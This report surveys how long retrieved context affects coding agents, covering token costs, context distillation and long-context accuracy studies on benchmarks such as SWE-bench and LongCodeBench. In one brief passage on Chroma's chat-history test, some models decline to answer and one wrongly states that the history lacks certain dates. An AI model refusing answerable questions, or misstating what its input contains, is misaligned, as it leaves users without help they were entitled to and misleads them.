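# Long retrieved context in coding agents: whether it impairs their understanding of a task, and how context distillation condenses it

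## Coding agents, retrieved context and the two meanings of context distillation

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project in a loop, issuing commands and reading their output until it submits a change to the code. The model only produces text, so a surrounding program, the scaffold, builds each prompt, supplies the tools and runs the commands. Real projects have thousands of files, so an agent has to fetch most of what it needs to know, mostly source code but also documentation and sometimes solutions to earlier problems. Retrieved context is the material that a search step or the agent itself fetches and adds to the prompt.

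Much of the material a coding agent retrieves has no bearing on the task. Many researchers hold that, besides adding expense, reading a lot of irrelevant code makes a model understand the task less well and pick worse actions. One proposed remedy is context distillation, in which a separate module condenses the retrieved material to what the task needs before the model reads it. Both the claim and the remedy depend on how text gets into an agent's prompt and how long it stays there. Models take in text as tokens (a token is often a word or part of one), and providers bill by the token. Each model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once.

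### One bug report through the loop

*SWE-Pruner* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent handled a bug report about the Django web framework. The bug is in the component that works out which database changes a project needs. When a developer turns an ordinary field into a foreign key (a reference to another table), the component fails to record that the change depends on that other table. The agent used the mini-SWE-agent scaffold. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, puts the scaffold's core at roughly 100 lines of Python around a single tool, the command shell.

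The first prompt contains general instructions and the bug report. The model responds with brief reasoning and one command, such as a `grep` for the name of the failing operation. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output, called an observation, to the conversation. The model then rereads the whole conversation and issues its next command. In the Django run, which took 42 steps, the agent searched 8 times and read files 12 times, going through `autodetector.py` one section at a time. It made 18 edits, changed how the code looks up foreign-key dependencies, and wrote throwaway scripts to check its understanding of the code. An agent in this set-up submits its work with a fixed command that prints a diff, a line-by-line list of its changes. The complete sequence of messages, commands and observations is called the trajectory.

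The bug belongs to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues from 12 Python projects. The agent receives the issue text and the project as it stood when the issue was filed. The benchmark withholds a test suite and a reference fix, according to *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026). An issue counts as resolved only if the patched project passes the tests, including those that check that existing behaviour still works. The resolve rate is the share of attempted issues that are resolved. In Wang and colleagues' baseline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 353 of the 500, or 70.6%, so one percentage point is five issues. Most of the tasks are small, and human experts judged that only three would take a professional more than four hours. The scaffold is still used with current models. For instance, *CrossSWE* (2026) ran GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on it.

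### Why the prompt keeps growing

Mini-SWE-agent keeps one list of messages, sends all of it at every step, and never shortens it. Kumar (2026), in *TurnCost*, writes the size of the prompt at turn *t* as

$$C_t = C_0 + \sum_{j<t} (o_j + r_j)$$

where $C_0$ is the opening prompt, $o_j$ the model's own output at turn *j*, and $r_j$ the observation that followed it. An observation that arrives after turn *j* of a run with *T* turns therefore passes through the model *T − j* more times. A 1,000-token file excerpt that the agent reads at step 5 of 42 accounts for 37,000 tokens of input by the end. If every turn adds the same amount *a*, total input comes to $T C_0 + a\,T(T-1)/2$, so doubling the length of a run roughly quadruples the second term.

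This is how short observations add up to high token use. Kumar found median observations of only 118 to 286 tokens in 600 published trajectories, yet the Django run above consumed 857,371 tokens, an average of about 20,400 per step. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on SWE-bench Verified and found that agentic tasks used on the order of a thousand times as many tokens as code chat or single-turn code reasoning, with input driving the cost. They also traced one run, on a bug in the astronomy library Astropy, and found that rereading old text formed a gradually rising baseline cost, with spikes when the agent added something new, such as a file or a test log. Providers discount the unchanged beginning of a prompt (prefix caching), but the discount does not reduce the number of tokens the model processes (*FlowPlan*, 2026).

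Wang and colleagues found that reading used most of the tokens in mini-SWE-agent's runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, reading commands such as `cat`, `grep` and `head` accounted for 76.1% of tokens, running programs for 12.1%, and editing for 11.8%. With GLM-4.6, an open model, reading accounted for 67.5%. It is unclear whether these counts include text carried over from earlier rounds. The GLM-4.6 total is about 4.3 million tokens, equal to only five or six full runs at the average length reported in the same work, so either the sample was small or the count covers only new text.

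Other scaffolds give quite different shares. In Kumar's trajectories from OpenHands and SWE-agent, edits produced 51.8% of observation tokens, while reading and running programs together produced 43.7%. The editing tools in those scaffolds print the changed part of the file back to the agent, whereas an in-place shell edit normally prints nothing. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) attributes 45–56% of tokens to execution and 35–39% to editing for three agents on program repair. Differences in labeling probably explain part of the spread, since a `cat` typed into a shell can count as reading or as execution. The 76.1% figure seems reasonable for one bare scaffold but unrepresentative of coding agents in general. A safer figure is Kumar's finding that observations of all kinds made up 66–74% of what was added to the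 conversation.

### The fixed pipeline

An agent chooses its own next step. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that removes this choice. The system first gives the model the bug report and a tree of file names, and prompts it to pick the files that look suspicious. A search using embeddings (numerical representations of text that can be compared for similarity) finds further candidate files. The model then receives skeletons of the chosen files, which contain declarations but no function bodies, and picks classes and functions. Next it receives the full code of those classes and functions and picks the places to edit. The system extracts each place with ten lines on either side, joins the extracts, and prompts the model to write a patch.

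Agentless generates each patch in a single call. It samples 40 patches per issue, filters them by running tests, and submits the most frequent one that remains. With GPT-4o it resolved 96 of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, an earlier subset, at $0.70 each, which was then the best open-source result. Agents have long since passed that score, but *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) still used a simplified version of the pipeline to train and evaluate a model on repair.

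Tao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, describe a basic pipeline in which a retriever maps a task to some context and a generator maps the task and context to code. When such a pipeline calls a model to repair code, the model has only the retrieved context to work from and cannot open another file. *PatchPilot* (2025) notes that one such pipeline, Agentless, cannot revise its diagnosis when the candidate patches fail validation. An agent can go back and look again, but everything it opened before stays in its context.

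### Why retrieval returns too much

A retriever has to select relevant code before anyone knows the fix. Leaving out a needed function is a more serious error than including an unneeded one, which uses tokens and may distract the model. The omission can prevent the model from writing the correct patch, because it has no other way to learn a project's private names and conventions. *Compressing Code Context for LLM-based Issue Resolution* (Jia, Barr and Mechtaev, 2026) gives an example from the plotting library Matplotlib, where the developers' fix inserts a single statement that relies on an internal interface a bug report would hardly mention. Code elements that a correct patch depends on are called fix ingredients, and they need not resemble the bug report.

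So systems fetch whole files, or the ten best matches, even though this includes code they don't need. Even then, they can miss relevant files. When Agentless prompted the model to pick out suspicious files, the selection came to 3,221 lines of code, and for 78.67% of issues it contained the files that the developers had changed. A smaller selection would presumably lower that percentage.

Jia and colleagues also measured the surplus. For 3,157 bugs they searched Agentless's retrieved code for a subset that still led a model to a passing patch and from which nothing more could go. On average 4.15 of 49.6 code segments survived; pooled over all the bugs, the share was 8.4%. It was above 11% for small contexts of up to 20 segments and below 2% for those with more than 200, which suggests that wider retrieval mostly adds noise. (The figures hold for the one model that wrote the test patches,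 and another might need more or less.)

An agent that has found the right file but not the relevant lines will often open a long stretch of it, and so read more code than it needs. The eleven systems in Barbaste and colleagues' study rely on text search, file-name patterns and syntax parsers, and none retrieves code by embeddings. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes this kind of search as loading data "just in time". Anthropic's own agent, Claude Code, starts with a file of project notes in the prompt and searches for the rest.

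### What "understanding a task" can mean

Experiments on this subject measure behaviour, so researchers have to infer understanding from it. They use several behavioural proxies, which sometimes give conflicting results.

The most direct way to test an agent's understanding of code is to ask it questions about the code. In the benchmark SWE-QA, agents answer questions about whole repositories and a language model grades the answers. Long Code QA measures the percentage of correct answers. Models can answer some questions correctly without reading the code. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a small model, Seed-Coder-8B, answered 37.5% of the Long Code QA questions correctly when given no code and 49.1% when given all of it.

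The commands an agent chooses during a run give some evidence of how well it understands the task. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses trajectories to study how agents locate faulty code, when they edit, and how they respond to test results. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues, 2026) counts re-fetches, which are reads where at least 80% of the distinct lines had already appeared in an earlier read. Bai and colleagues compared repeated runs on the same issue and found that the expensive runs had more repeat views and repeat edits of the same file. An agent may return to a file because it lost track of it, or because it is being careful before an edit.

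Another measure is where the agent edits. Xia and colleagues check whether a patch covers every file, function or line that the developers' fix covered. The share of patches that do so mostly rises and falls with the resolve rate, but one commercial system in their comparison covered the right files in 90.7% of issues and resolved only 23.67%. Evidently an agent can find the right place to edit without knowing what to change there, and a valid fix can also be in a different place from the developers' fix.

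Most claims in the field rest on the last proxy, whether the patch passes the tests. Users care about this result, but it gives only one yes or no after dozens of steps. Some passes require little understanding, since Xia and colleagues found that 4.3% of the issue descriptions in SWE-bench Lite contained the exact fix. Agents can also fail for reasons other than misunderstanding. Another 10% of the descriptions lacked information that a solver would need, and on a different Django bug, Wang and colleagues' baseline agent hit its resource limits after 164 steps and about 7 million tokens. A lower resolve rate with more context can therefore establish that the context did harm, but arguing that misunderstanding was the cause requires one of the other proxies.

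### Two meanings of context distillation

The term has an older meaning, which has nothing to do with shortening text. Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, had a prompt that made a language model behave as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The prompt took up room in the context window and cost computation every time. They therefore trained the model to behave as if the prompt were present, by minimising

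$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here $p_0(X \mid C)$ is the probability that the original model gives to text *X* after the prompt *C*, and $p_\theta(X)$ is the probability under the model in training, which does not see the prompt. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far the second distribution departs from the first, and is zero when they match. Testers seemed to notice a small loss of quality compared with the prompted original. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) notes that this method cannot outperform the prompted model, since that model is the training target. *Efficient LLM Context Distillation* (2024) uses "context distillation" in the older sense and cites another early paper, *Learning by Distilling Context*.

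In work on coding agents the phrase has come to mean condensing the text itself. Jia and colleagues call their search for the smallest adequate set of code a context distillation algorithm, and Anthropic writes that summarising a long conversation "distills the contents of a context window". The weights of the coding model stay as they are, and a shorter text remains in the prompt. The older technique suits a prompt that is the same in every conversation, because one round of training then serves all of them. Retrieved code differs from issue to issue and changes as the agent edits it, so there would rarely be enough reuse to repay the training. (Jia and colleagues do go on to train a small model, SWEzze, on the results of their search. What it learns is which code to keep.)

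### Where condensing can happen

In a fixed pipeline, the compressor (the module that condenses the context) runs between retrieval and the repair call, as SWEzze does. In an agent, a compressor can act on each observation as it arrives. SWE-Pruner, for example, intercepts the output of a reading command and passes on only the lines it scores as relevant to the agent's current question. Alternatively, the scaffold can rewrite the older part of the conversation after the model has read it. It may replace old outputs with a placeholder (masking), have a model pick out passages to delete, or substitute a summary for a whole stretch of the run (compaction). *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (2026) also distinguishes compressing observations from trimming the history, and Wang and colleagues left history methods out of their comparison on the ground that those methods solve a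 different problem.

The practical difference is whether the model ever receives the original text. If a compressor removes text before the call or on arrival, the model never receives it and may have no sign that anything is missing. Jia and colleagues leave a marker with the number of omitted lines. Wang and colleagues warn the agent in the prompt that filtered code may lack details and explain how to reread the passage unfiltered. With later trimming, the model can use the full text before it is cut, but rewriting the history interferes with prefix caching. Timing appears to matter a good deal. When Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues randomly deleted parts of trajectories, deletion on arrival reduced the number of solved tasks far more often than the same deletion two turns later.

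## Why a longer input can make a language model less accurate

Advocates of condensing context assume that surplus text makes a model less accurate as well as more expensive to run. Much of the evidence comes from a simpler setting than an agent's, in which a model reads one prompt and gives one answer. In that setting, accuracy can fall because the input is long, because the relevant passage sits where the model uses it poorly, or because the prompt contains distractors, which look relevant to the task but do not help and may mislead. Studies often do not separate these causes, and code fetched from a repository can introduce all three at once. The right remedy depends on the cause. Reordering a prompt can fix a bad position without making the prompt any shorter, and a compressor that keeps whatever resembles the bug report may keep the distractors.

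### How attention spreads over a prompt

Current language models combine information from different tokens through a mechanism known as attention. When the model processes a token, it computes a score for every token so far, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes a weighted average of the information it holds for those tokens. It does this in many layers, with several separate sets of weights in each. A token with score $s_i$ gets the weight

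$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose one relevant token scores 6 and *n* irrelevant tokens score 0. Since $e^6$ is about 403, the relevant token's weight is 403/(403 + *n*). That is 80% with 100 irrelevant tokens, 29% with 1,000, 3.9% with 10,000 and 0.4% with 100,000. To keep the weight at 80% among 10,000 irrelevant tokens, the model would have to raise the score from 6 to about 10.6. A distractor that scores 5 takes as much weight as 148 irrelevant tokens, so adding one to the 100-token case cuts the relevant token's weight from 80% to 62% and shifts weight to misleading content.

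The formula and the arithmetic are established, but it is conjecture that dilution causes the wrong answers people observe. The example holds the scores fixed, whereas a trained model computes them from the text and can learn to separate relevant from irrelevant tokens more sharply. Anthropic's guide to context engineering describes an "attention budget" that each new token depletes, and notes that *n* tokens form *n*² pairs. But the model still computes every pair, so the growth in pairs means more computation, not necessarily lower accuracy. The guide also offers another explanation, that training data contains fewer long sequences than short ones, so models get less practice at connecting tokens that are far apart. Anthropic expects a gradual decline rather than a sudden failure, but the guide reports no experiment of its own on either mechanism.

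### Distraction and position in the models of 2023

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) nearly separates the effect of distraction from that of length. The researchers added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 easy arithmetic problems, which barely changed the length. For example, one problem gives Claire's age in two years and asks for Jessica's age now, and the added sentence is about the age of Claire's father twenty years ago. Each problem had many variants with different added sentences, and it counted as solved only if the model answered all of them correctly. By this strict measure, the models solved at most 18% of the problems that they could originally solve with the same prompting method. When the researchers sampled 20 solutions per problem, at least one was correct in up to 99.7% of cases, so the models could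 still do the arithmetic. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information helped. Accuracy also depended on whether the added sentence shared names with the original problem, but the size of the added numbers made little difference.

Related text can sometimes help a model. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B tended to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" or "football". When the prompt first stated that Russian is the main language of Russia, the top completions shifted to "Spanish" and similar words. Unrelated or random text slightly lowered the score of the correct word in most of the models tested. Code that resembles the code to be fixed could plausibly help or mislead the model.

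*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known study of how the position of information in the input affects accuracy. It tested models on questions accompanied by 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that passage while the rest of the input stayed the same. Accuracy was highest when the passage was at the beginning or end and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of questions correctly when given only the right passage and 56.1% when given none. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the worst position, it did worse than with no passages at all.

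Versions of the same models with larger context windows gave nearly identical curves. Liu and colleagues also ran a simpler test, in which the model had to look up a random identifier in a list of up to 300 pairs. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect, but several other models again did worst when the pair they needed was in the middle. Putting the question before the data as well as after it made the models nearly perfect on the lookup test but hardly changed the results on Wikipedia passages.

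The U-shaped curve, in which accuracy is lowest for facts in the middle of the input, is a poor guide to where newer models will fail. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) attributed this drop to training that never taught models that any position can matter. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on questions whose answers lay in short segments anywhere in a text of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens largely removed it. *HELMET* (2024) tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally favoured the most recent text. With long inputs, they often did better on facts in the middle than on facts at the start. A preference for recent text would help a coding agent use its latest observation, which comes last, but could make it overlook details in the bug report, which comes first.

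### Length when the model can still find the evidence

Neither of the 2023 experiments isolates length. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, set out to do so. They split short problems into evidence, which they put at the start of the prompt, and a question, which they put at the end, and inserted filler between them. The problems came from four sources:

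- VarSum, a synthetic task that lists 50 variables and asks for the sum of three
- GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, here with worked steps included in the evidence
- MMLU, a multiple-choice exam
- HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python programming problems

In a separate run, they had the model copy out the evidence and question word for word, and counted any deviation as a failure.

The researchers ran the full set of controls on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They first used essays as filler, then replaced the essays with whitespace, which should distract very little. Next they blocked the model's attention to the filler, so that only the distance between evidence and question differed from the short prompt. Finally, they moved the whitespace in front of the evidence, which put the evidence right next to the question. The table shows the change in accuracy,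 in percentage points, at about 30,000 tokens of filler.

| Model and task | Accuracy without filler | Essays between | Whitespace between | Filler hidden from attention | Whitespace in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, VarSum | 96.0 | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 | −20.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 87.8 | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 | −7.1 |
| Llama, MMLU | 63.2 | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 | −19.4 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 57.3 | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 | −18.3 |
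| Mistral, VarSum | 68.0 | −66.0 | −28.0 | −34.0 | −17.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 70.6 | −34.2 | −30.0 | −15.1 | −7.9 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 54.1 | −20.3 | −14.0 | −11.8 | −10.1 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8 | −34.8 | −11.0 | −7.9 | −9.8 |

(The accuracies without filler come from the essay runs. Each experiment ran only once, and Mistral's GSM8K score without filler varied between 64.2 and 70.6 across set-ups, so gaps of a few points between columns mean little.)

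The losses given in the study's summary range from 13.9% to 85%. These appear to be percentage points from the essay runs on the two small models, and they leave out some milder results, such as Llama's 5.4-point loss on GSM8K at 7,500 tokens. The models could mostly still find the evidence. Llama copied it perfectly for 97% of MMLU problems, both without filler and with 30,000 tokens of filler, yet its accuracy fell by 24.2 points. Mistral's copying score on MMLU, however, dropped by 28.9 points at 30,000 tokens, close to the limit of its 32,000-token window. Copying text on request also does not prove that a model uses it when solving the problem. In one example with 25,000 spaces, a model restated that *x2* equals 100, then answered that it could not find *x3* because it did not have the value of *x2*.

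Comparing columns gives a rough idea of how much each cause contributes. On VarSum, Llama's loss shrinks from 85 points to 48 when blank space replaces the essays, and to 20 when the evidence also moves next to the question. If the effects simply add up, the content of the filler accounts for 37 points, distance for 28 and length alone for 20. On MMLU, almost the whole loss remains after both changes. How much each cause contributes evidently depends on the task, so a finding about one kind of problem may not apply to another.

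Dilution cannot explain the losses in the runs with hidden filler, because a token that the model cannot attend to takes no share of the attention weights. Yet Llama lost at least as much accuracy in those runs as with visible whitespace. More likely, the model handles large distances badly, and Du and colleagues point to a bias towards certain positions that models acquire in training. When the whitespace is placed in front, the distance stays short but the blank tokens can still take some of the weight, so dilution remains possible. No run removed both mechanisms at once, so "length alone" in the study's title covers at least two mechanisms, and the experiments do not show how much each contributes.

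The other three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0, received only the version with whitespace in the middle. The researchers did not measure their copying because the models sometimes refused to recite long inputs. Their accuracy generally fell much less. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost nothing on VarSum, 7.0 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on MMLU, while Gemini gained 6.2 points on GSM8K. Claude's results are harder to interpret. Its reported fall of 67.6 points on MMLU leaves it at 14.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests refusals or badly formatted answers rather than weaker reasoning. The table also prints identical figures for Claude on VarSum and HumanEval, probably by mistake.

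### Code, and reciting the evidence first

On HumanEval, the evidence was a function's definition and description, and the question was the instruction to write the function. With essays as filler, Llama's accuracy fell from 57.3% to 37.2% at 7,500 tokens, 16.4% at 15,000 and 9.7% at 30,000. Mistral's accuracy fell from 34.8% to zero, even though it copied out the problem more reliably with the filler than without it. The larger models lost far less accuracy when the filler was whitespace. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o was down 3.1 points and Gemini 1.8, although Gemini had been down 11.0 points at 7,500 tokens.

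The HumanEval test is the part of the study closest to a coding agent's work. An agent's prompts can reach such lengths, and the Django run described earlier averaged about 20,400 tokens per step. But writing a single function from a clear description is much easier than fixing a bug in a large project, and neither essays nor spaces resemble the surplus code an agent reads. LongCodeBench, by contrast, uses code from real repositories. The HumanEval losses are large enough to take seriously for small models but modest for larger ones, and the whitespace runs do not show how misleading code would affect the larger models.

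Du and colleagues also tried a remedy: they prompted the model to recite the relevant evidence, then started a new prompt containing only the recited text and the problem. This is a simple form of context distillation in which the model condenses its own input. On GSM8K with about 26,000 tokens of essays added as filler, it raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. Some of that gain is unrelated to length, because the method also added 5.6 points when there was no filler. They tested GPT-4o on two question-answering tasks from RULER, a long-context benchmark. The largest gain was on the harder task at 32,000 tokens, where accuracy rose from 68.4% to 72.4%. At 128,000 tokens, the gain was 2.2 points.

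The method depends on the model finding everything it needs in the first step. The open models did not always do this on RULER, and reciting then made their results worse. This step is harder for an agent working on a repository, because it may not yet know which code it will need.

### Chroma's study of "context rot"

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) popularised the idea that models become less reliable as their input grows. Chroma makes a retrieval database, so it has a commercial interest in developers selecting text instead of filling the context window. But the study covered 18 models, and Chroma published the code.

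In most of the experiments, a model has to answer a question about one sentence, the "needle", hidden in a long collection of essays or research papers. Chroma tested eight needles per question, at eight input lengths and eleven positions. The needle's position made no notable difference, but accuracy fell as the input got longer, and it fell faster when the needle's wording was less similar to the question's. This matters for code because a bug report and the function at fault may share few words.

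Chroma asked models for the best writing advice from a college classmate and added distracting sentences, such as one about advice from a college professor. One distracting sentence lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, and the effect was larger in longer inputs. Length and distraction therefore seem to compound each other, though this test used only one needle (the sentence containing the answer) per collection. Oddly, all 18 models did better on average when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text. Chroma does not explain this result or the general decline in accuracy with longer inputs.

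A more realistic test used 306 questions about past chats. Models answered either from the full history, about 113,000 tokens, or from the relevant parts alone, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. Allowing models to reason at length raised their scores on both versions, but a gap remained. Because people had marked the relevant parts in advance, the comparison shows how much ideal selection could help. It cannot separate the effects of length, scattered evidence and distractors, since the full history has all three. Part of the gap also reflects caution, as Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 often declined to answer, in one case wrongly stating that the history lacked certain dates.

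In a final experiment, models had to copy a text of 25 to 10,000 words that repeated the same word throughout, except for one different word. They made more errors as the text got longer, and placed the different word most accurately when it came early. Because the output grows with the input, the errors could come from writing a long text as much as from reading one.

### Long-context scores in 2026

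The effect has probably shrunk a good deal, but the published scores do not allow a clean measurement. Context windows have grown to a million tokens in models such as Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). Mai and Attia (2025) stressed in *HELM Long Context*, which introduced Stanford's independent leaderboard, that a model with a large window does not necessarily use it well. In September 2025, they found that models still had room to improve on many of the long-context tests they chose.

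The most informative recent figures come from GraphWalks, which gives a model a large network of linked nodes and has it trace paths from a starting point. Agentpedia, a secondary source, reports the scores from Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 fell 11.7 points, from 91.1 out of 100 with inputs of up to 256,000 tokens to 79.4 with inputs of up to a million. The older Opus 4.8 fell 17.8 points, from 85.9 to 68.1. As Chroma pointed out, a longer input in this test also means a bigger network to search, so both drops probably overstate the harm from length. On an easier GraphWalks task, which asks only for the nodes that link directly to a given one, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens, so it has little trouble finding items in a very long input but is less reliable at reasoning across many of them.

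The long-context section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports only a coding test, ProgramBench, in which an agent receives a compiled program and its documentation and has to write code that behaves the same way. The agent works in five episodes, each with a fresh budget of up to a million tokens. Opus 5 passed 83% of the hidden tests after the first episode and 93% after the fifth, compared with 80% and 90% for Opus 4.8. These are strong results on a long task, but there is no run with a smaller budget or a condensed context to compare them with, so it is unclear whether the length did any harm.

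Anthropic also says that Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens, though this is a developer's description of its own product. Practitioners still treat long contexts as a problem. *The State of Context Engineering* (Breunig, 2026) lists several ways they fail, including superfluous information that lowers the quality of responses. A favourite example there involves an older model, though: Gemini 2.5 Pro, which spent many hours in a Pokémon game looking for an item it did not need. In a web-search test of Opus 5, Anthropic had the scaffold start condensing the conversation at 200,000 tokens, a fifth of the context window. The stated purpose was to let the agent work beyond a million tokens in total, so the setting may reflect cost as much as any loss of accuracy.

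## Long retrieved code when the model must answer in one pass

Other long-context tests use real code instead of essays or blank space. A model receives a bug report with a large amount of code and must write the fix in a single reply. Resolve rates were mostly low, and the better models usually did worse as the prompt grew. Length may not have been the main reason, because most of these tests required an answer format that models handle badly even when the code is short.

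### The first results, from SWE-bench

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested models on the full benchmark of 2,294 issues, in projects averaging 438,000 lines of code. It ranked each project's files with BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula, and put the top files into the prompt up to a token limit. Raising the limit brought in more of the files that the developers had changed, but the models resolved fewer issues.

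| Token limit | Needed files retrieved (average) | Claude 2 | SWE-Llama 13b | SWE-Llama 7b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 29.6% | 1.96% | 0.70% | 0.70% |
| 27,000 | 44.4% | 1.87% | 0.48% | 0.31% |
| 50,000 | 51.1% | 1.22% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

For Claude 2, this is a drop from about 45 issues to 28. The SWE-Llama models are weaker evidence because Jimenez and colleagues had trained them on prompts that contained only files that needed editing, which taught the models to edit every file they saw.

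The researchers also tried oracle localisation, in which the prompt contains exactly the files that the true fix changes. Claude 2 resolved 4.8% of issues this way. When the researchers cut these files down to the edited lines plus 15 lines on either side, Claude 2's rate rose to 5.9%, ChatGPT-3.5's rose from 0.5% to 1.1%, and GPT-4's rose from 1.7% (on a random quarter of the issues) to 3.4%.

Part of the gain comes from fitting more prompts into the context window. Whole files often exceeded ChatGPT-3.5's window of about 16,000 tokens, so it produced patches for only 1,262 issues, compared with 1,811 after trimming. Claude 2's window held 96% of the untrimmed prompts, and its gain was about 26 issues. The trimmed prompt also reveals where the fix belongs, which a real compressor would have to infer. The gain is therefore an optimistic estimate of what trimming could have done for these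 models.

### LongCodeBench

*LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of test to a million tokens. The repair part of the benchmark has six groups of 100 tasks, with prompts of roughly 32,000 to one million tokens. Each prompt contains the files that the true fix changes, so a model can't fail because a search step missed them. The rest of the prompt consists of randomly chosen files from the same repository. The table gives the percentage of issues resolved.

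| Model | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29 | 19 | 15 | 3 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23 | 25 | 22 | 24 | 12 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 6 | 5 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 10 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Four open models (Qwen2.5-14B, Jamba 1.5, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 Scout) never got above 3%.

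Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fall from 29% to 3% is the benchmark's best-known result, but the 3% figure may be misleading because many prompts in the 256K group may not have fitted in the model's window. Those prompts averaged about 260,000 tokens by the benchmark's file counts. Anthropic sold the model with a window of 200,000 tokens, although Rando and colleagues list it at 256,000. The resolve rate still halved up to 128K, where the prompts did fit. Gemini 2.5 Pro held steady up to 256K and then dropped to 7% at a million tokens.

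The 32K group draws on 12 repositories and the 1M group on only seven, so some of the difference may come from the issues themselves rather than from context length. With 100 issues per group, chance alone could produce a gap of about ten points between two rates near 20%.

The other part of the benchmark has 443 multiple-choice questions about whole repositories. Rando and colleagues removed any question that GPT-4 could answer without seeing the code. Most models did about as well on large repositories as on small ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65.5% at 32K and 66.6% at 256K, and GPT-4.1 rose from 72.6% at 32K to 80.0% at a million tokens. Only two models' scores fell steeply, Jamba's from 72.8% to 54.2% at 256K and Qwen2.5's from 70.2% to 40.0% at a million tokens. Choosing among four answers is much easier than writing a patch, and these groups also contain different repositories. But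 if answering questions is a fair proxy for understanding code, most of these models understood long code about as well as short code, and the repair results need further explanation.

Rando and colleagues also tested whether the kind of filler matters by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a smaller version of the repair test with either random files or files that BM25 had ranked as relevant. The link between length and failure was statistically clearer with random files (p = 0.005) than with BM25 files (p = 0.025); the latter result missed the study's significance threshold of 0.01. A p-value doesn't measure the size of an effect, so this comparison can't establish which filler does more harm. The result is still mildly surprising, since files that resemble the issue ought to be more distracting.

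### Bug fixing at 64,000 tokens

*The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (Raju, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The researchers filled prompts to 64,000 tokens with code that BM25 had ranked as relevant, and added every file that the true fix needed. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, an open coding model, resolved 7% of the issues, and GPT-5-nano, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model, resolved none.

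Raju and colleagues' evidence is too limited to establish their conclusion that long prompts exceed what current models can reason over. They tested only two small models at this length and report no single-reply run with a short prompt, so there is no baseline for measuring a drop in performance. The failures they describe also suggest a cause besides prompt length, since many patches had wrong line numbers and others changed files that did not exist in the repository. The researchers checked by hand that their processing of the output had not introduced these errors.

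### Why a raw diff can fail by itself

A diff in the standard unified format begins each block of changes with a header such as `@@ -159,26 +159,37 @@`. This one means that the block starts at line 159 and covers 26 lines of the old file and 37 lines of the new one. A model writes from left to right, so it has to give both counts before writing the lines they describe. GPT-5-nano wrote the header above in a patch for Matplotlib, and the counts in the header exceeded the length of the patch. A program that applies patches strictly will reject such a block even if the change is right.

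In *Diff-XYZ*, Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues (2025) measured this difficulty separately from bug fixing. They gave models the old and new versions of a file and asked them to write the diff. GPT-4o's unified diffs reproduced the new version exactly in only 41% of cases. Its success rate was 73% with a search-and-replace format, in which the model quotes the old lines and then gives their replacement. The same switch of format raised GPT-4.1's rate from 81% to 95%. The unified-diff figures probably understate the problem, because the researchers ignored the line numbers in headers wherever they could.

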